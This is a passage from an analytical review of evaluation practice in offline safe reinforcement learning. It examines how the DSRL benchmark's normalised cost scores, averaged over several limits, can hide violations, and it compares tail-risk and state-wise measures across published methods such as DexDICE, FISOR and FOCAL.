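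It is unclear how often later papers use the filters. They are easy to skip, since DSRL's example code marks them as optional and leaves the line that applies them inactive. Seo and colleagues wanted precise control over the size and quality of their data, so they trained new policies instead of filtering DSRL's recordings.

### DexDICE: ten safe runs and ten successful ones

Seo and colleagues also reused the DSRL recordings for a different problem. They argue that a cost function is often hard to write down, and that demonstrations that are both safe and successful are expensive to collect. It may be easier to get some demonstrations from a careful person and others from a fast one. Their method, DexDICE, learns from two such sets without using rewards or costs.

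A trajectory is labeled safe if its episodic cost is below a limit of 20, 40 or 80, depending on the task. It is labeled high-return if its return is higher than that of 90% of the safe trajectories, whatever its cost. The learner receives ten randomly chosen trajectories with each label, plus the full dataset without labels.

The overlap between high-return and safe trajectories varies widely by task. In the easier Goal task for the car, 47% of the high-return trajectories are also safe, so about five of the ten successful demonstrations would be safe. In the easier Circle task for Point, 3% of the high-return trajectories are also safe. Some of the overlap in Goal may be luck, because a car that drives straight to the goal can achieve a high return and stay safe if the layout leaves its path clear.

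DexDICE first trains a classifier to distinguish steps in the safe demonstrations from steps in the full dataset. It uses the classifier's scores to define a region of familiar safe behaviour, with a threshold that rejects at most 1% of the safe demonstrators' steps. It then searches this region for the behaviour closest to the high-return demonstrations. Finally, it clones the recorded actions, giving more weight to those that fit this behaviour. The safe demonstrations therefore limit where the policy may go, but it does not have to drive as slowly as the safe demonstrators did.

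Seo and colleagues tested the result on all 38 tasks with five random seeds. The table includes three methods that they adapted to use the same information. DemoDICE-S also imitates both sets, but it is drawn towards the safe drivers' actions as well as the states they visit. CDT and TraC normally need rewards and costs, so they were given estimates based on the two sets.

| Method | Tasks within the cost limit | Tasks with the best return among safe methods (ties count) |
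|---|---|---|
| DexDICE | 31 | 19 |
| DemoDICE-S | 32 | 9 |
| TraC, guessed labels | 29 | 9 |
| CDT, guessed labels | 20 | 8 |
| Behaviour cloning of the high-return set | 5 | 1 |

DexDICE outperforms DemoDICE-S on reward but not on safety. Its average normalised return was 0.37 against 0.27 on the Safety-Gymnasium tasks, and 0.50 against 0.33 on MetaDrive. Guessed rewards and costs do not explain CDT's violations, because CDT also stayed within the limit on 20 tasks when it had the true ones. With the true labels, FISOR, another offline safe RL method, stayed within the limit on 34 tasks, though generally with lower returns.

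These scores measure something different from DSRL's usual ones. DSRL normally gives a learner the cost of every step and a limit to meet. Here the limit only determines which runs count as safe demonstrations, and the learner has to infer what those runs have in common. This is closer to the position of someone who can recognise safe driving but not define it, although that person would have to sort the runs without DSRL's cost records. The unlabelled data also keep DSRL's broad coverage. Between 2% and 9% of the trajectories in each dataset are both safe and high-return, so the data already contain the combination DexDICE is meant to find.

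Seo and colleagues prove that an ideal version of the policy would, with high probability, never enter the unsafe region, but the proof assumes that every step in the safe demonstrations is harmless. The re-curated data can violate this assumption, because a run labeled safe in the easier Goal task may include up to 39 steps inside hazards. The trained policy also differs from the ideal one. In a check on six tasks, about 15% of its actions fell outside the estimated safe region. Correcting actions as the policy ran reduced this to about 1% and lowered the average return from 0.65 to 0.62.

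Changing the limit used to label data as safe does not reliably adjust the policy's caution. Seo and colleagues repeated the training on six tasks with labelling limits from half to one and a half times the original. Every policy stayed within the original limit, but their behaviour changed irregularly. The hopper's average normalised cost was 0.93 with the strictest labels and 0.49 with the loosest, the opposite of what an operator would want. Its return was 0.47 at the default setting and no more than 0.20 at any other. Some of this variation is noise, since the results come from five seeds and the cost at the strictest setting has a standard error of 0.39.

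To test the effect of data quality, Seo and colleagues trained four policies on each of six tasks, covering every combination of safe or unsafe behavior with high or medium return, and mixed their runs in known proportions. DexDICE kept its advantage over a wide range of mixtures, but struggled when it had only two safe demonstrations or when at most 5% of the high-return demonstrations were safe. These controlled datasets make it clear what data a learner had, but each contains a few distinct styles of behavior instead of DSRL's continuous spread.

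Another dataset comes from a real wheeled robot, which had to reach a goal past two obstacles. One person drove it by joystick for 114 episodes, of which ten were deliberately aggressive and ten deliberately cautious. DexDICE reached the goal in all ten trials, in about 17 seconds on average, and never came closer to an obstacle than the 0.65-metre safety distance. A policy cloned from the cautious runs succeeded in eight trials and took 36 seconds. The data resemble one operator's log much more than anything in DSRL does, and DexDICE still worked. But the test used only one arena, and ten successes in ten trials are compatible with a true failure rate as high as about one in four.

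## What do the standard scores measure, and what can they miss?

DSRL scores an algorithm on each task by its normalised reward and normalised cost. A policy counts as safe if its normalised cost is at most 1, and the best algorithm is the safe one with the highest reward. Each score averages results over three cost limits, so a policy can exceed the strictest limit by more than 50% and still count as safe.

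### Two formulas and 180 episodes

Liu and colleagues place a policy's return on a scale set by the recordings for the task:

normalised reward = (R − r_min) / (r_max − r_min)

R is the policy's average return in testing, and r_min and r_max are the lowest and highest returns recorded for the task. Filtering the dataset doesn't change r_min or r_max, so policies trained on filtered and full data get scores on the same scale.

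The formula for cost compares the policy with the cost limit instead:

normalised cost = (C + ε) / (κ + ε)

C is the policy's average episodic cost. Liu and colleagues include ε, a small positive number, only when the limit κ is zero, to prevent division by zero. None of DSRL's limits is zero, so the score is C/κ.

Suppose that the recorded returns in the Goal task range from 0 to 44. The careful driver, with a return of 39.6 and no cost, gets a normalised reward of 0.90 and a normalised cost of 0. The direct driver, with a return of 44 and an episodic cost of 80, gets a normalised reward of 1. Its normalised cost is 4 at a cost limit of 20, 2 at 40 and 1 at 80.

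DSRL uses these three limits for the Safety-Gymnasium tasks, and 10, 20 and 40 for BulletSafetyGym and MetaDrive. Earlier studies of safe RL had tested at a single limit. For each limit, Liu and colleagues test an algorithm with three random seeds and 20 episodes per seed, then average all 180 episodes (3 limits × 3 seeds × 20 episodes) into one reward and one cost. They compare this average to the area under the curve, which summarises a classifier's performance over all possible thresholds.

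One CDT policy can serve all three limits, and BC-All ignores the limit. The other five algorithms need retraining for each limit. For those five, the average measures whether the algorithm works at several limits, not whether a trained policy can adjust to a different one.

Liu and colleagues score the policy from the end of training. The choice of checkpoint matters because an algorithm's results can fluctuate from one to the next. According to *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026), which proposes a method for DSRL, the developers of an earlier method tested it every 20,000 steps over a million steps and reported the best result. Choosing among 50 checkpoints this way requires access to the simulator during training, which offline learning is supposed to do without.

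DSRL's own scores also depend to some extent on the simulator. Liu and colleagues wanted to find out what each algorithm could do at its best, so they chose its training settings by testing policies in the simulator, and they tuned the safety settings at a limit of 40. Someone with only a log of real driving could not tune an algorithm this way and might get worse results.

### How a violation disappears in the average

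A driver in the Goal task might cut through four blocked legs per episode, whatever the limit. Each leg adds 8 steps in a hazard, so the episodic cost is 32. Under limits of 20, 40 and 80, the normalised costs are 1.6, 0.8 and 0.4, which average 0.93. Because this average is below 1, the driver counts as safe, even though it exceeds the strictest limit by 60%. Its costs under the two looser limits are low enough to offset the violation.

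For any policy with a constant cost C, the average normalised cost is:

(C / 3) × (1/κ₁ + 1/κ₂ + 1/κ₃)

This is at most 1 whenever:

C ≤ 3 / (1/κ₁ + 1/κ₂ + 1/κ₃)

The right-hand side is the harmonic mean of the three limits. It is about 17.1 for limits of 10, 20 and 40, and about 34.3 for limits of 20, 40 and 80. In both cases, a policy that ignores the limits can exceed the strictest one by up to 71% and still pass.

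A policy that adjusts to the limit can have an even larger violation without its average normalised cost rising above 1. If it incurs no cost at limits of 40 and 80 but a cost of 60 at a limit of 20, its average is exactly 1. A policy can also count as unsafe even though it meets most of the limits. A constant cost of 38 is within the limits of 40 and 80, but the average is 1.11.

One of DSRL's published results appears to contain such a violation. On PointGoal1, the easier Goal task for the Point robot, BC-All has a normalised cost of 0.95, which Liu and colleagues mark as safe. BC-All's behaviour doesn't depend on the limit, so its raw cost should be about 0.95 × 34.3 = 32.6, which would be 63% above the limit of 20.

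This is an inference, because Liu and colleagues publish no costs for the separate limits. It also assumes that they scored BC-All as they describe, but their reported standard deviation of 0.07 over the 180 episodes is hard to reconcile with that description. Dividing a constant cost by the limits of 20, 40 and 80 would alone produce a standard deviation of about 0.5. They may have averaged over the limits before calculating it.

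An independent measurement supports the inference. *Certified Safety Curation* reports a raw cost of 36.94 over 100 episodes for BC-All trained on the same data. The raw cost inferred from DSRL's score is within 15% of the measured cost on eight of the ten navigation tasks that the two studies share. The figures disagree much more on the Velocity tasks, so this check supports the inference only for navigation tasks. A raw cost of 36.94 would give a normalised cost of 1.08, so BC-All might not be marked safe on PointGoal1 if it were trained again.

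The same calculation applies to BC-All's other results. A policy that ignores the limit and has a normalised cost between 0.58 and 1 passes on average but violates the strictest limit. Liu and colleagues mark BC-All as safe on seven tasks, and on four of these (PointGoal1, both of Point's Push tasks and the car's harder Push task) its normalised cost falls in this range.

Chance also affects scores close to 1. Suppose a policy has a cost of 80 in a quarter of its episodes and no cost in the rest, so its true average is exactly 20. Over the 60 episodes that DSRL runs at each limit, the standard error of the average is about 4.5, so at a limit of 20 the measured score would often be as low as 0.8 or as high as 1.2.

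Averaging over tasks can hide large violations on individual tasks. BC-Safe has an average normalised cost of 0.58 on MetaDrive, but its cost is 0.40 or less on eight tasks and 3.25 on the ninth.

Publishing the cost at each limit would solve the first of these problems, and it needs no new experiments, since Liu and colleagues already run the episodes. If a single number is necessary, researchers could average only the excess over each limit:

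average of max(0, C/κ − 1)

This is zero only if the policy meets all three limits. For BC-All on PointGoal1, it would be about 0.21 if the inferred raw cost is correct. The comparison with the area under a curve is misleading here. When comparing classifiers, good performance at one threshold can reasonably make up for poor performance at another, but staying well below a limit of 80 does not help an operator who needs a limit of 20.

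### What a reward of 1 means

A normalised reward of 1 corresponds to the highest return in the recordings, which may come from an unsafe run. In the Goal example, the direct driver sets the top of the scale by ignoring hazards. The careful driver's 0.90 could be the best any policy can achieve without entering a hazard, but someone who saw only that score might conclude that a better algorithm could gain another 0.10.

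The size of this problem varies between tasks. On the cheetah's Velocity task, CDT has a reward of 1.00 and a cost of 0.01, so staying safe sacrifices almost no reward on this scale. On Point's easier Circle task, COptiDICE, a method that reweights the recorded behaviour, has a reward of 0.86, but its cost is 5.5 times the limit. The best safe result there is CDT's 0.59. The highest achievable safe reward may be close to 0.59 or well above it. Finding out would require an estimate of the reward-cost frontier. In tasks with random layouts, the best recorded safe run is a poor substitute for that estimate because its reward may reflect luck.

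Luck also affects the top of the scale, because r_max comes from a single episode while R is an average over many. If one recorded layout happened to place each goal close to the previous one, no policy could match that episode's return on average, so even an ideal unconstrained policy would score below 1.

A score of zero is similarly ambiguous, because it represents the worst recorded run, not a robot that does nothing. Policies can score well below zero. On the ant's Velocity task, CPQ has a reward of −1.01, so its return was below the worst recorded return by about the full range of recorded returns. This result alone lowers CPQ's average reward over the 21 Safety-Gymnasium tasks from 0.34 to 0.27.

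These faults do not change how two algorithms rank on the same task at the same limits, because the same linear formula is applied to both returns. They matter when someone compares scores between tasks, averages them, or treats the distance from 1 as room for improvement.

### Safe because it does nothing

CPQ's result on the ant task counts as safe because its cost is zero. Its results are similar on all nine MetaDrive tasks, with an average reward of −0.06 and an average cost of 0.06, and Liu and colleagues mark it as safe on all nine. The reward in MetaDrive comes mainly from progress along the road, so a score below that of the worst recorded drive suggests that the car barely moved.

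A parked car satisfies a limit on collisions, speeding and leaving the road, so it is correct to mark its policy as safe. But that mark doesn't distinguish a policy that has learned to drive carefully from one that has failed to learn to drive, and a count of the tasks on which an algorithm is safe credits both equally. For this reason, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) judge cost and return together in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*.

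Liu and colleagues' second rule, which favours the safe algorithm with the highest reward, usually prevents an inactive policy from winning, but it fails when every more active policy is unsafe. On the car's harder Button task, BC-Safe is the only safe algorithm of the seven, so it wins with a reward of −0.01. It wins the easier Button tasks for the car and Point in the same way, with rewards of 0.07 and 0.06. A reader who sees only which algorithm is marked as the winner would not know that these policies accomplish very little.

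### Limits that are too loose or too tight

DSRL applies the same three limits to every task in a family, although the recorded costs differ widely. The table shows each limit as a share of the highest recorded episodic cost, using the rounded figures from Liu and colleagues.

| Task | Highest recorded cost | Strictest limit | Middle limit | Loosest limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BulletSafetyGym, car, Run (CarRun) | 40 | 25% | 50% | 100% |
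| MetaDrive, medium difficulty (3 tasks) | 50 | 20% | 40% | 80% |
| Safety-Gymnasium, Point, easier Goal | 100 | 20% | 40% | 80% |
| Safety-Gymnasium, Point, easier Circle | 200 | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| BulletSafetyGym, ant, Circle | 200 | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Safety-Gymnasium, car, harder Circle | 400 | 5% | 10% | 20% |

CarRun's loosest limit excludes almost none of the recordings, so BC-Safe is practically the same learner as BC-All there. A policy that copies the recorded drivers will pass at this limit whether or not it has learned anything about safety, and its low score makes the average over all three limits look better.

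A limit near the highest recorded cost can still reveal a serious failure when a learner departs from the recorded behaviour. BEAR-Lag, which combines estimated Q-functions with an adjustable cost penalty, has an average normalised cost of 7.78 on CarRun. If its cost was about the same at each limit, it was around 133 per episode, more than three times the highest recorded cost. However, such a limit cannot show whether a policy gives up reward for safety when meeting the limit requires it.

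A limit can also be too strict to show which method is better. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) argues that limits should scale with the difficulty of the task. To test this, the study applied a limit of 20 to six Safety-Gymnasium tasks, without using DSRL's datasets. In Push and Button, all four methods had returns close to zero, which made them hard to compare. In Goal, the methods' returns still differed under the same limit, falling between about 6 and 24.

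A limit of 20 is also the strictest DSRL uses for these families, and BC-Safe's near-zero rewards on Button fit the same pattern. Liu and colleagues intended the low limits to be difficult, because they leave few safe trajectories and many unsafe ones with high rewards. A difficult limit is informative as long as some algorithm can meet it and still do the task, but readers can't check this when the results are averaged with those from looser limits.

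### Four stated levels and two reported scores

Only the first two of the four levels that Liu and colleagues propose have a score in their headline table of results.

| Level | Requirement | Headline table |
|---|---|---|
| Safety compliance | The policy must not violate any safety constraint | Average normalised cost over three limits |
| Reward-seeking | The policy should earn as much as it can while staying safe | Average normalised reward over three limits |
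| Generalisation | The algorithm should learn from imperfect data and cope with unseen conditions | No score |
| Outlier sensitivity | Abnormal trajectories with high reward and low cost should not mislead the algorithm | No score |

A policy can pass in the table without meeting even the first level. "Any" violation would include exceeding the strictest limit, but a policy can do that and still pass. The score for the second level shows whether one safe policy earns more reward than another on the same task, but not how much reward a safe policy could have earned.

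The definition of generalisation includes adapting to unseen requirements. The three limits don't test this for the five algorithms that need retraining, because those algorithms receive the limit before training starts. For CDT, a new limit does test whether a trained policy can adapt. However, a low average doesn't show that it did, because a policy that behaves the same way at all three limits can also pass. A response curve would show whether the policy's behaviour changes with the limit.

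Liu and colleagues average the results of their filter experiments over families of tasks, so readers cannot see how well an algorithm handled outliers on a particular task. A paper that reproduces only the main table omits half of the proposed evaluation.

### The case for simple scores

DSRL uses only three limits because training takes so much computation. Each additional limit would require training 570 more policies (5 algorithms × 38 tasks × 3 seeds), and the experiments already took more than 50,000 CPU hours and 800 GPU hours. Three limits are a sensible compromise, but they would require no more computation if the results were reported separately instead of averaged.

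The scores are also easy to compare. Dividing the cost by its limit gives every task the same pass mark of 1, whether a cost of 40 means 40 steps in a hazard or some mixture of speeding and collisions. Researchers can reuse earlier results without repeating the experiments. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, uses three limits and three seeds per task, and lists its results next to those from DSRL. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, also use DSRL to test one trained policy at several limits.

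Keeping cost and reward separate gives safety priority. Under DSRL's rule, no amount of reward makes up for a normalised cost above 1. *Certified Safety Curation* also gives credit for reward only after the limit is met. The average also gives the strictest limit the most weight. For a policy with a constant cost, that limit contributes 57% of the average, the middle one 29% and the loosest 14%. A policy that fails badly at the strictest limit will usually fail overall, so the violations that the average misses are mostly moderate.

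Some later studies keep the formulas but test at a single stricter limit. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports its main results on BulletSafetyGym at a limit of 5. Keswani and colleagues use 10 for Safety-Gymnasium and 5 for the other two simulators. With one limit, a score of at most 1 means the measured average cost was within that limit, so averaging in results from looser limits can no longer hide a violation. However, results at one limit don't show how a method performs at others.

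Scores from these studies look like DSRL's but are not comparable with them. A policy with a raw cost of 32.6 has a normalised cost of 0.95 under DSRL's protocol and 3.26 at a limit of 10. The formula also needs checking, because *Beyond Hard Constraints* describes DSRL as normalising cost between its lowest and highest values, as it does reward. Under that formula, a score of 1 would mean the highest cost, whatever the limit. This may be only a slip in the text, but a reader who relied on it would misinterpret every cost in the paper. *Certified Safety Curation* avoids the ambiguity by reporting raw costs first, with limits of 20 and 25, and normalising them separately.

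Papers that report raw costs for single cost limits still average those costs over episodes. Keswani and colleagues point out that DSRL's criterion does not show whether a policy is safe at every step. Tetteh and Fleming measure the worst tenth of episodes separately.

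## Does a low average cost mean that a policy is safe?

A policy can have an average cost below the limit and still have some very bad episodes. Suppose two cars each drive 100 episodes of the Goal task under a cost limit of 20. The first car clips hazards in every episode but soon leaves them, so it incurs a cost of 15 in 60 episodes and 25 in the other 40. The second avoids hazards completely in 95 episodes, but in each of the other five it gets stuck in a hazard for 380 steps and incurs a cost of 380. Both cars average 19 and pass with a normalised cost of 0.95.

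Two other measures distinguish them. The violation rate is the share of episodes whose cost exceeds the limit. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the mean cost of the worst fraction of episodes, here the ten highest-cost episodes out of 100.

| Car | Mean cost | Violation rate | CVaR, worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent mild violations | 19 | 40% | 25 |
| Rare severe violations | 19 | 5% | 190 |

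The second car looks safer by violation rate, because that measure counts an episode with a cost of 25 the same as one with a cost of 380. The first looks safer by CVaR. The violation rate is the right measure of how often a rule is broken, and CVaR of how bad the worst episodes are.

The mean does put a ceiling on CVaR. Costs are never negative, so the worst tenth of episodes cannot average more than ten times the overall mean. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) gives the general form, for the worst fraction α:

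CVaR_α(C) ≤ E[C] / α

The second car reaches this ceiling because all of its cost falls in its worst ten episodes. The formula can also be applied to published tables. If a policy's normalised cost at a single limit is 0.1 or less, the average cost of its worst tenth of test episodes must have been within the limit. If its normalised cost is 1, that average could have been anywhere from one to ten times the limit.

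### The worst tenth in navigation tasks

Tetteh and Fleming measured this tail for five standard safe RL algorithms on three Safety-Gymnasium tasks with the Point robot. They call a policy tail-safe if the mean cost of its worst tenth of episodes (its CVaR) is within their cost limit of 25. They tested each trained policy for 100 episodes. They ran all five algorithms on the easier Goal task and two on each of the other tasks, with one to four training runs per result. As before, "Lag" marks an adjustable cost penalty.

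| Task | Algorithm | Return | Mean cost | CVaR, worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier Goal | TRPO-Lag | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| Easier Goal | SAC-Lag | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| Easier Goal | FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| Easier Goal | PPO-Lag | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| Easier Goal | CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| Harder Goal | TRPO-Lag | 7.9 | 87 | 350 |
| Harder Goal | SAC-Lag | 0.0 | 51 | 455 |
| Easier Button | FOCOPS | 11.1 | 86 | 246 |
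| Easier Button | TRPO-Lag | 5.2 | 79 | 353 |

None of the nine results is tail-safe, and the worst tenth of episodes averages between 4.4 and 18.2 times the cost limit. Only CPO on the easier Goal task has a mean cost within the limit, and about three quarters of its total cost comes from its worst ten episodes. A second comparison, of three algorithms on four navigation tasks, has two results out of twelve that meet the limit on average but exceed it in the tail, both on Point's easier Push task. One has a mean cost of 8, less than a third of the limit, and a CVaR of 76, about three times the limit.

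All three of these policies barely did their tasks, with returns between −0.1 and 2.9. The study therefore offers little evidence that standard algorithms often produce useful policies that look safe on average but are dangerous in the tail. In these navigation tasks, almost every policy that earns a good return already fails the ordinary mean test. The CVaR figures still show how much worse those policies can be than their averages.

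### Bringing the tail within the limit

Tetteh and Fleming then tried to reduce the tail without losing return. On the easier Goal task, they tested four kinds of stronger constraint:

- ignoring reward in states from which a violation seems unavoidable;
- telling the policy how much of its cost allowance remains, and penalising it once the allowance is spent;
- raising the cost penalty in response to the worst recent episodes instead of the average one;
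- estimating the spread of future costs for each action and penalising the upper end.

All four failed in the same way. As the pressure to reduce cost increased, return fell towards zero, but CVaR stayed above about 130. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that this happened because hazards lie where the robot has to go, which makes it hard to penalise dangerous states without also discouraging the robot from doing the task. They did not test this explanation separately.

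The results were much better in four of the Velocity tasks. On the cheetah's task, PPO-Lag had a return of 3,146 and a CVaR of 581. OQ-SAC, an algorithm that Tetteh and Fleming adapted from earlier work, had a CVaR of zero and a return of 2,868, about 9% lower than PPO-Lag's. OQ-SAC was tail-safe in every run with the cheetah, ant and hopper, and in four of five with the walker.

Tetteh and Fleming also controlled the tail with SAC-Lag, which isn't designed to do so. In single runs, they trained it to meet a lower average cost, 10 for the cheetah and 5 for the hopper, and its CVaR was within the original limit of 25. However, the cheetah's return was only 1,693.

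Tetteh and Fleming conclude that the tail can be controlled when a policy can reliably produce safe, high-return episodes. OQ-SAC kept every cheetah test episode within the limit, with a median return of 2,931. On the easier Button task, only 7% of its episodes were both safe and high in return. The conclusion partly restates the result, because a policy whose episodes are nearly all safe will usually have a small tail. It is more useful as a reason to check whether a task allows safe, productive episodes in most layouts. A running robot controls its own speed, but a navigating robot's safety also depends on where the simulator puts the hazards.

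Task type perfectly predicts the outcome in the study, so the results cannot show which feature of navigation is responsible. Tetteh and Fleming varied the number of hazards in the easier Goal task, with one training run for each number. CVaR rose from 41 with one hazard to 177 with eight, while return stayed near 27. The rise was not steady. The policy trained with two hazards kept 94% of its episodes within the limit but had a CVaR of 116, while the policy trained with four kept only 62% within the limit but had a CVaR of 82. Real policies can therefore also have a lower violation rate but a higher CVaR than others.

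All of these policies learned online, so the figures do not directly apply to offline learning. An offline learner might have lower costs in its worst episodes because it copies cautious behavior in the recordings, or higher costs because it reaches situations that the recordings don't cover. DSRL includes the same Point tasks, so researchers could test this by saving the cost of each test episode. They would need more than DSRL's usual 20 episodes per seed, because the worst tenth of 20 is only two episodes.

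### How long a violation lasts

CVaR uses only the total cost of each episode, so it cannot show how that cost accumulated. The direct driver from the Goal example crosses ten hazards and spends 8 steps in each, which gives an episodic cost of 80. A car that stays in one hazard for 80 consecutive steps has the same total.

In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) propose a measure that separates these cases, the expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC). They divide the longest unbroken run of steps with a cost in each trajectory by the trajectory's length, take the highest value in each batch of trajectories, and average these values over batches. In a 1,000-step episode, the value would be 0.008 for the direct driver and 0.08 for the stationary car.

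Dividing by length also corrects for episodes that end early. A hopper that falls early has little time to add cost, so its total may be low only because it fell. If it was speeding for most of its short run, its EMCC is still high.

Eckel and colleagues designed EMCC to assess safety during online training. On one of their test tasks, two algorithms had the same average cost per step over training, 0.11, but their EMCC values in the last third of training were 0.20 and 0.50. Offline learners do not explore, but researchers could calculate EMCC for a finished policy's test episodes if they saved the cost at every step.

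A low value on this measure is not enough to show that a policy is safe. In three versions of the test task, Eckel and colleagues found that TRPO-Lag achieved low values late in training by driving straight through the forbidden area on the shortest path. Its final policies still had an average cost of 9 or more, against a limit of 5. One long violation also scores worse than several short ones on this measure. That is reasonable for overheating equipment, but if each entry into a hazard causes harm, ten short crossings are worse than one long stay.

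### Constraints on every step

A state-wise constraint avoids this choice by requiring the policy to obey the rule at every step. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*, introduced FISOR, an offline method with this aim. It relies on a violation function h, which assigns a positive number to any state that breaks the rule and zero or a negative number to any other. The value of a state s is the worst violation still to come under the safest possible policy:

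V(s) = min over policies π of [ max over steps t of h(s_t) ], starting from s

If V(s) is at most zero, at least one policy can avoid every future violation from state s. The feasible set consists of all such states. A car just outside a hazard, moving too fast to stop or swerve, has a cost of 0 at that step but is outside the feasible set. A car parked in the same place has the same cost but is in the feasible set.

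Setting the cost limit to zero would express the same requirement in the usual form. Costs are never negative, so their average is zero only if the probability of a violation is zero. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states its constraint this way. Zheng and colleagues argue that such a constraint is hard to learn from directly, because a perfectly safe state has an expected future cost of exactly zero and even a small overestimate makes it look unsafe. The violation function leaves a margin. If h is −1 for every permitted state, a safe state has a value of −1, and an error of 0.01 doesn't change its classification.

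FISOR estimates the feasible set from the recordings. Inside the set, it looks for the highest-reward actions that keep the system there. Outside it, where some violation is unavoidable, it ignores reward and tries to minimize the violation. FOCAL, the method of Keswani and colleagues, makes the same division but trains its policy differently. At each step, it generates 16 candidate actions, discards those it estimates to be unsafe, and takes the remaining one with the highest estimated reward. If none remain, it takes the candidate with the lowest estimated hazard.

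Zheng and colleagues aim for no violations because any positive limit on average cost allows some chance of an unsafe outcome, which they consider unacceptable in safety-critical industry. They add that choosing a good limit takes engineering judgement and that the best value varies between tasks. Removing the limit means designers don't have to choose one, but operators can no longer raise it to relax the rule.

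### A mean-cost score for a state-wise aim

FISOR and FOCAL aim for zero cost, but researchers score them by DSRL's normalised cost under a positive limit. Keswani and colleagues took their limits from Zheng and colleagues and tested both methods on 26 DSRL tasks, with three training runs of 20 episodes each. *EpiFlow* (2026), which also needs no cost limit, uses a limit of 10 only for reporting.

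| Tasks | Limit | FISOR reward | FISOR cost | FOCAL reward | FOCAL cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium (9) | 10 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| BulletSafetyGym (8) | 5 | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.17 |
| MetaDrive (9) | 5 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.70 |

FOCAL and FISOR were the only two of the eight methods compared that had a normalised cost below 1 on all 26 tasks. FOCAL earned more reward than FISOR on 16 tasks, most of them outside MetaDrive. These are good results for a limit on average cost, especially a strict one.

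Average costs are much less useful for judging whether a policy avoids violations altogether. FOCAL's mean cost was zero on ten of 26 tasks, so violations occurred on the other 16. FISOR's was zero on seven. On MetaDrive, FOCAL's average cost was nearly three times FISOR's, for about the same reward. FISOR came closer there to the state-wise aim of no violations, but the two methods count as equally safe under the pass mark.

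The same positive average can also come from very different distributions of violations. In the car's easier Goal task, FOCAL's normalised cost of 0.80 corresponds to an average of 8 hazard steps per episode. The car might have spent 8 steps in a hazard in every episode, or 80 steps in one episode out of ten and none in the others. For a state-wise claim, the most informative simple score would be the share of episodes with no violations. Even a perfect policy might not reach 100%, because some episodes could start outside the feasible set.

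Only a mean cost of zero establishes state-wise safety, and only for the episodes tested. Keswani and colleagues also compared FOCAL's hazard estimates with what happened later in each episode. In three BulletSafetyGym tasks, the estimates had classed the chosen action as safe at 12.5% to 25.7% of the steps where a violation was happening or still to come. One of these was the car's Circle task, for which the main results give a cost of 0.00. The published error rates imply violations in at least four of the roughly 20 episodes in this check, so the check must have used different episodes or another trained policy. FOCAL can therefore break the rule on this task despite the zero in the main results.

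Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that FOCAL offers no state-wise guarantee in use. Zheng and colleagues go further and claim that FISOR is the only method in their comparison to "guarantee safety satisfaction in all tasks". An average cost below a positive limit cannot guarantee that every step is safe.

### Where harm adds up

A limit on average cost is the correct specification for some kinds of harm. In *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) consider a limit on the total over an episode suitable for energy consumption and overuse of resources, and a limit at each step necessary for avoiding accidents and damage. Motor wear, the cost used for SaFormer, is the kind of harm that a limit on the total suits. If wear is proportional to torque, 100 episodes with a cost of 19 each wear a motor as much as 95 episodes with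 no cost and five with a cost of 380 each. A state-wise rule against all torque would stop the robot from moving.

This argument holds only if the harm grows in proportion to the cost and the same machine or person bears it across episodes. Radiation exposure illustrates the second condition. A limit on one worker's total dose over a year is reasonable, but the average dose across 100 workers could be low even if five of them each received a dangerous dose.

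An operator of many vehicles might also defend a limit on the average number of collisions per trip, since multiplying that average by the number of trips gives the expected total. This reasoning works only if collisions are about equally serious or the cost function accounts for differences in severity, such as between a collision that kills several people and one that only scratches a bumper.

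## What have the results shown, and how far do they depend on the protocol?

None of the seven algorithms that Liu and colleagues tested in 2024 stayed within the cost limit on all 38 DSRL tasks. By September 2026, a newer method had reportedly done so at a single limit of 10, which is as strict as any limit in DSRL. Better algorithms account for part of the improvement, and differences in limits, task selection and tuning account for the rest.

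### The 2024 baselines

For each algorithm, the table gives the number of tasks on which its average normalised cost was at most 1, and its average reward and cost for each family of tasks.

| Algorithm | Tasks within the limit (of 38) | Safety-Gymnasium: reward / cost | BulletSafetyGym: reward / cost | MetaDrive: reward / cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC-Safe | 31 | 0.34 / 0.75 | 0.52 / 0.82 | 0.18 / 0.58 |
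| CDT | 21 | 0.54 / 1.06 | 0.68 / 1.04 | 0.42 / 0.80 |
| CPQ | 20 | 0.27 / 2.79 | 0.33 / 1.12 | −0.06 / 0.06 |
| BEAR-Lag | 14 | 0.39 / 2.70 | 0.48 / 3.80 | 0.02 / 0.39 |
| BCQ-Lag | 8 | 0.50 / 3.29 | 0.74 / 3.11 | 0.54 / 2.05 |
| COptiDICE | 8 | 0.37 / 2.65 | 0.55 / 2.55 | 0.58 / 2.77 |
| BC-All | 7 | 0.46 / 3.03 | 0.64 / 3.36 | 0.42 / 2.06 |

BC-All earned a fair amount of reward but usually broke the limit. BC-Safe, which copies only the safe recordings, was the most reliable of the seven and earned modest rewards.

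Liu and colleagues consider CDT, the sequence model, better than BC-Safe on most tasks. CDT did achieve higher reward on 35 of 38 tasks, but it exceeded the cost limit on 17, compared with only seven for BC-Safe. On 15 of those 17 tasks, CDT's cost was less than twice the limit. On the 18 tasks where both methods stayed within the limit, CDT achieved higher reward on 15.

### Why some methods swing between timid and reckless

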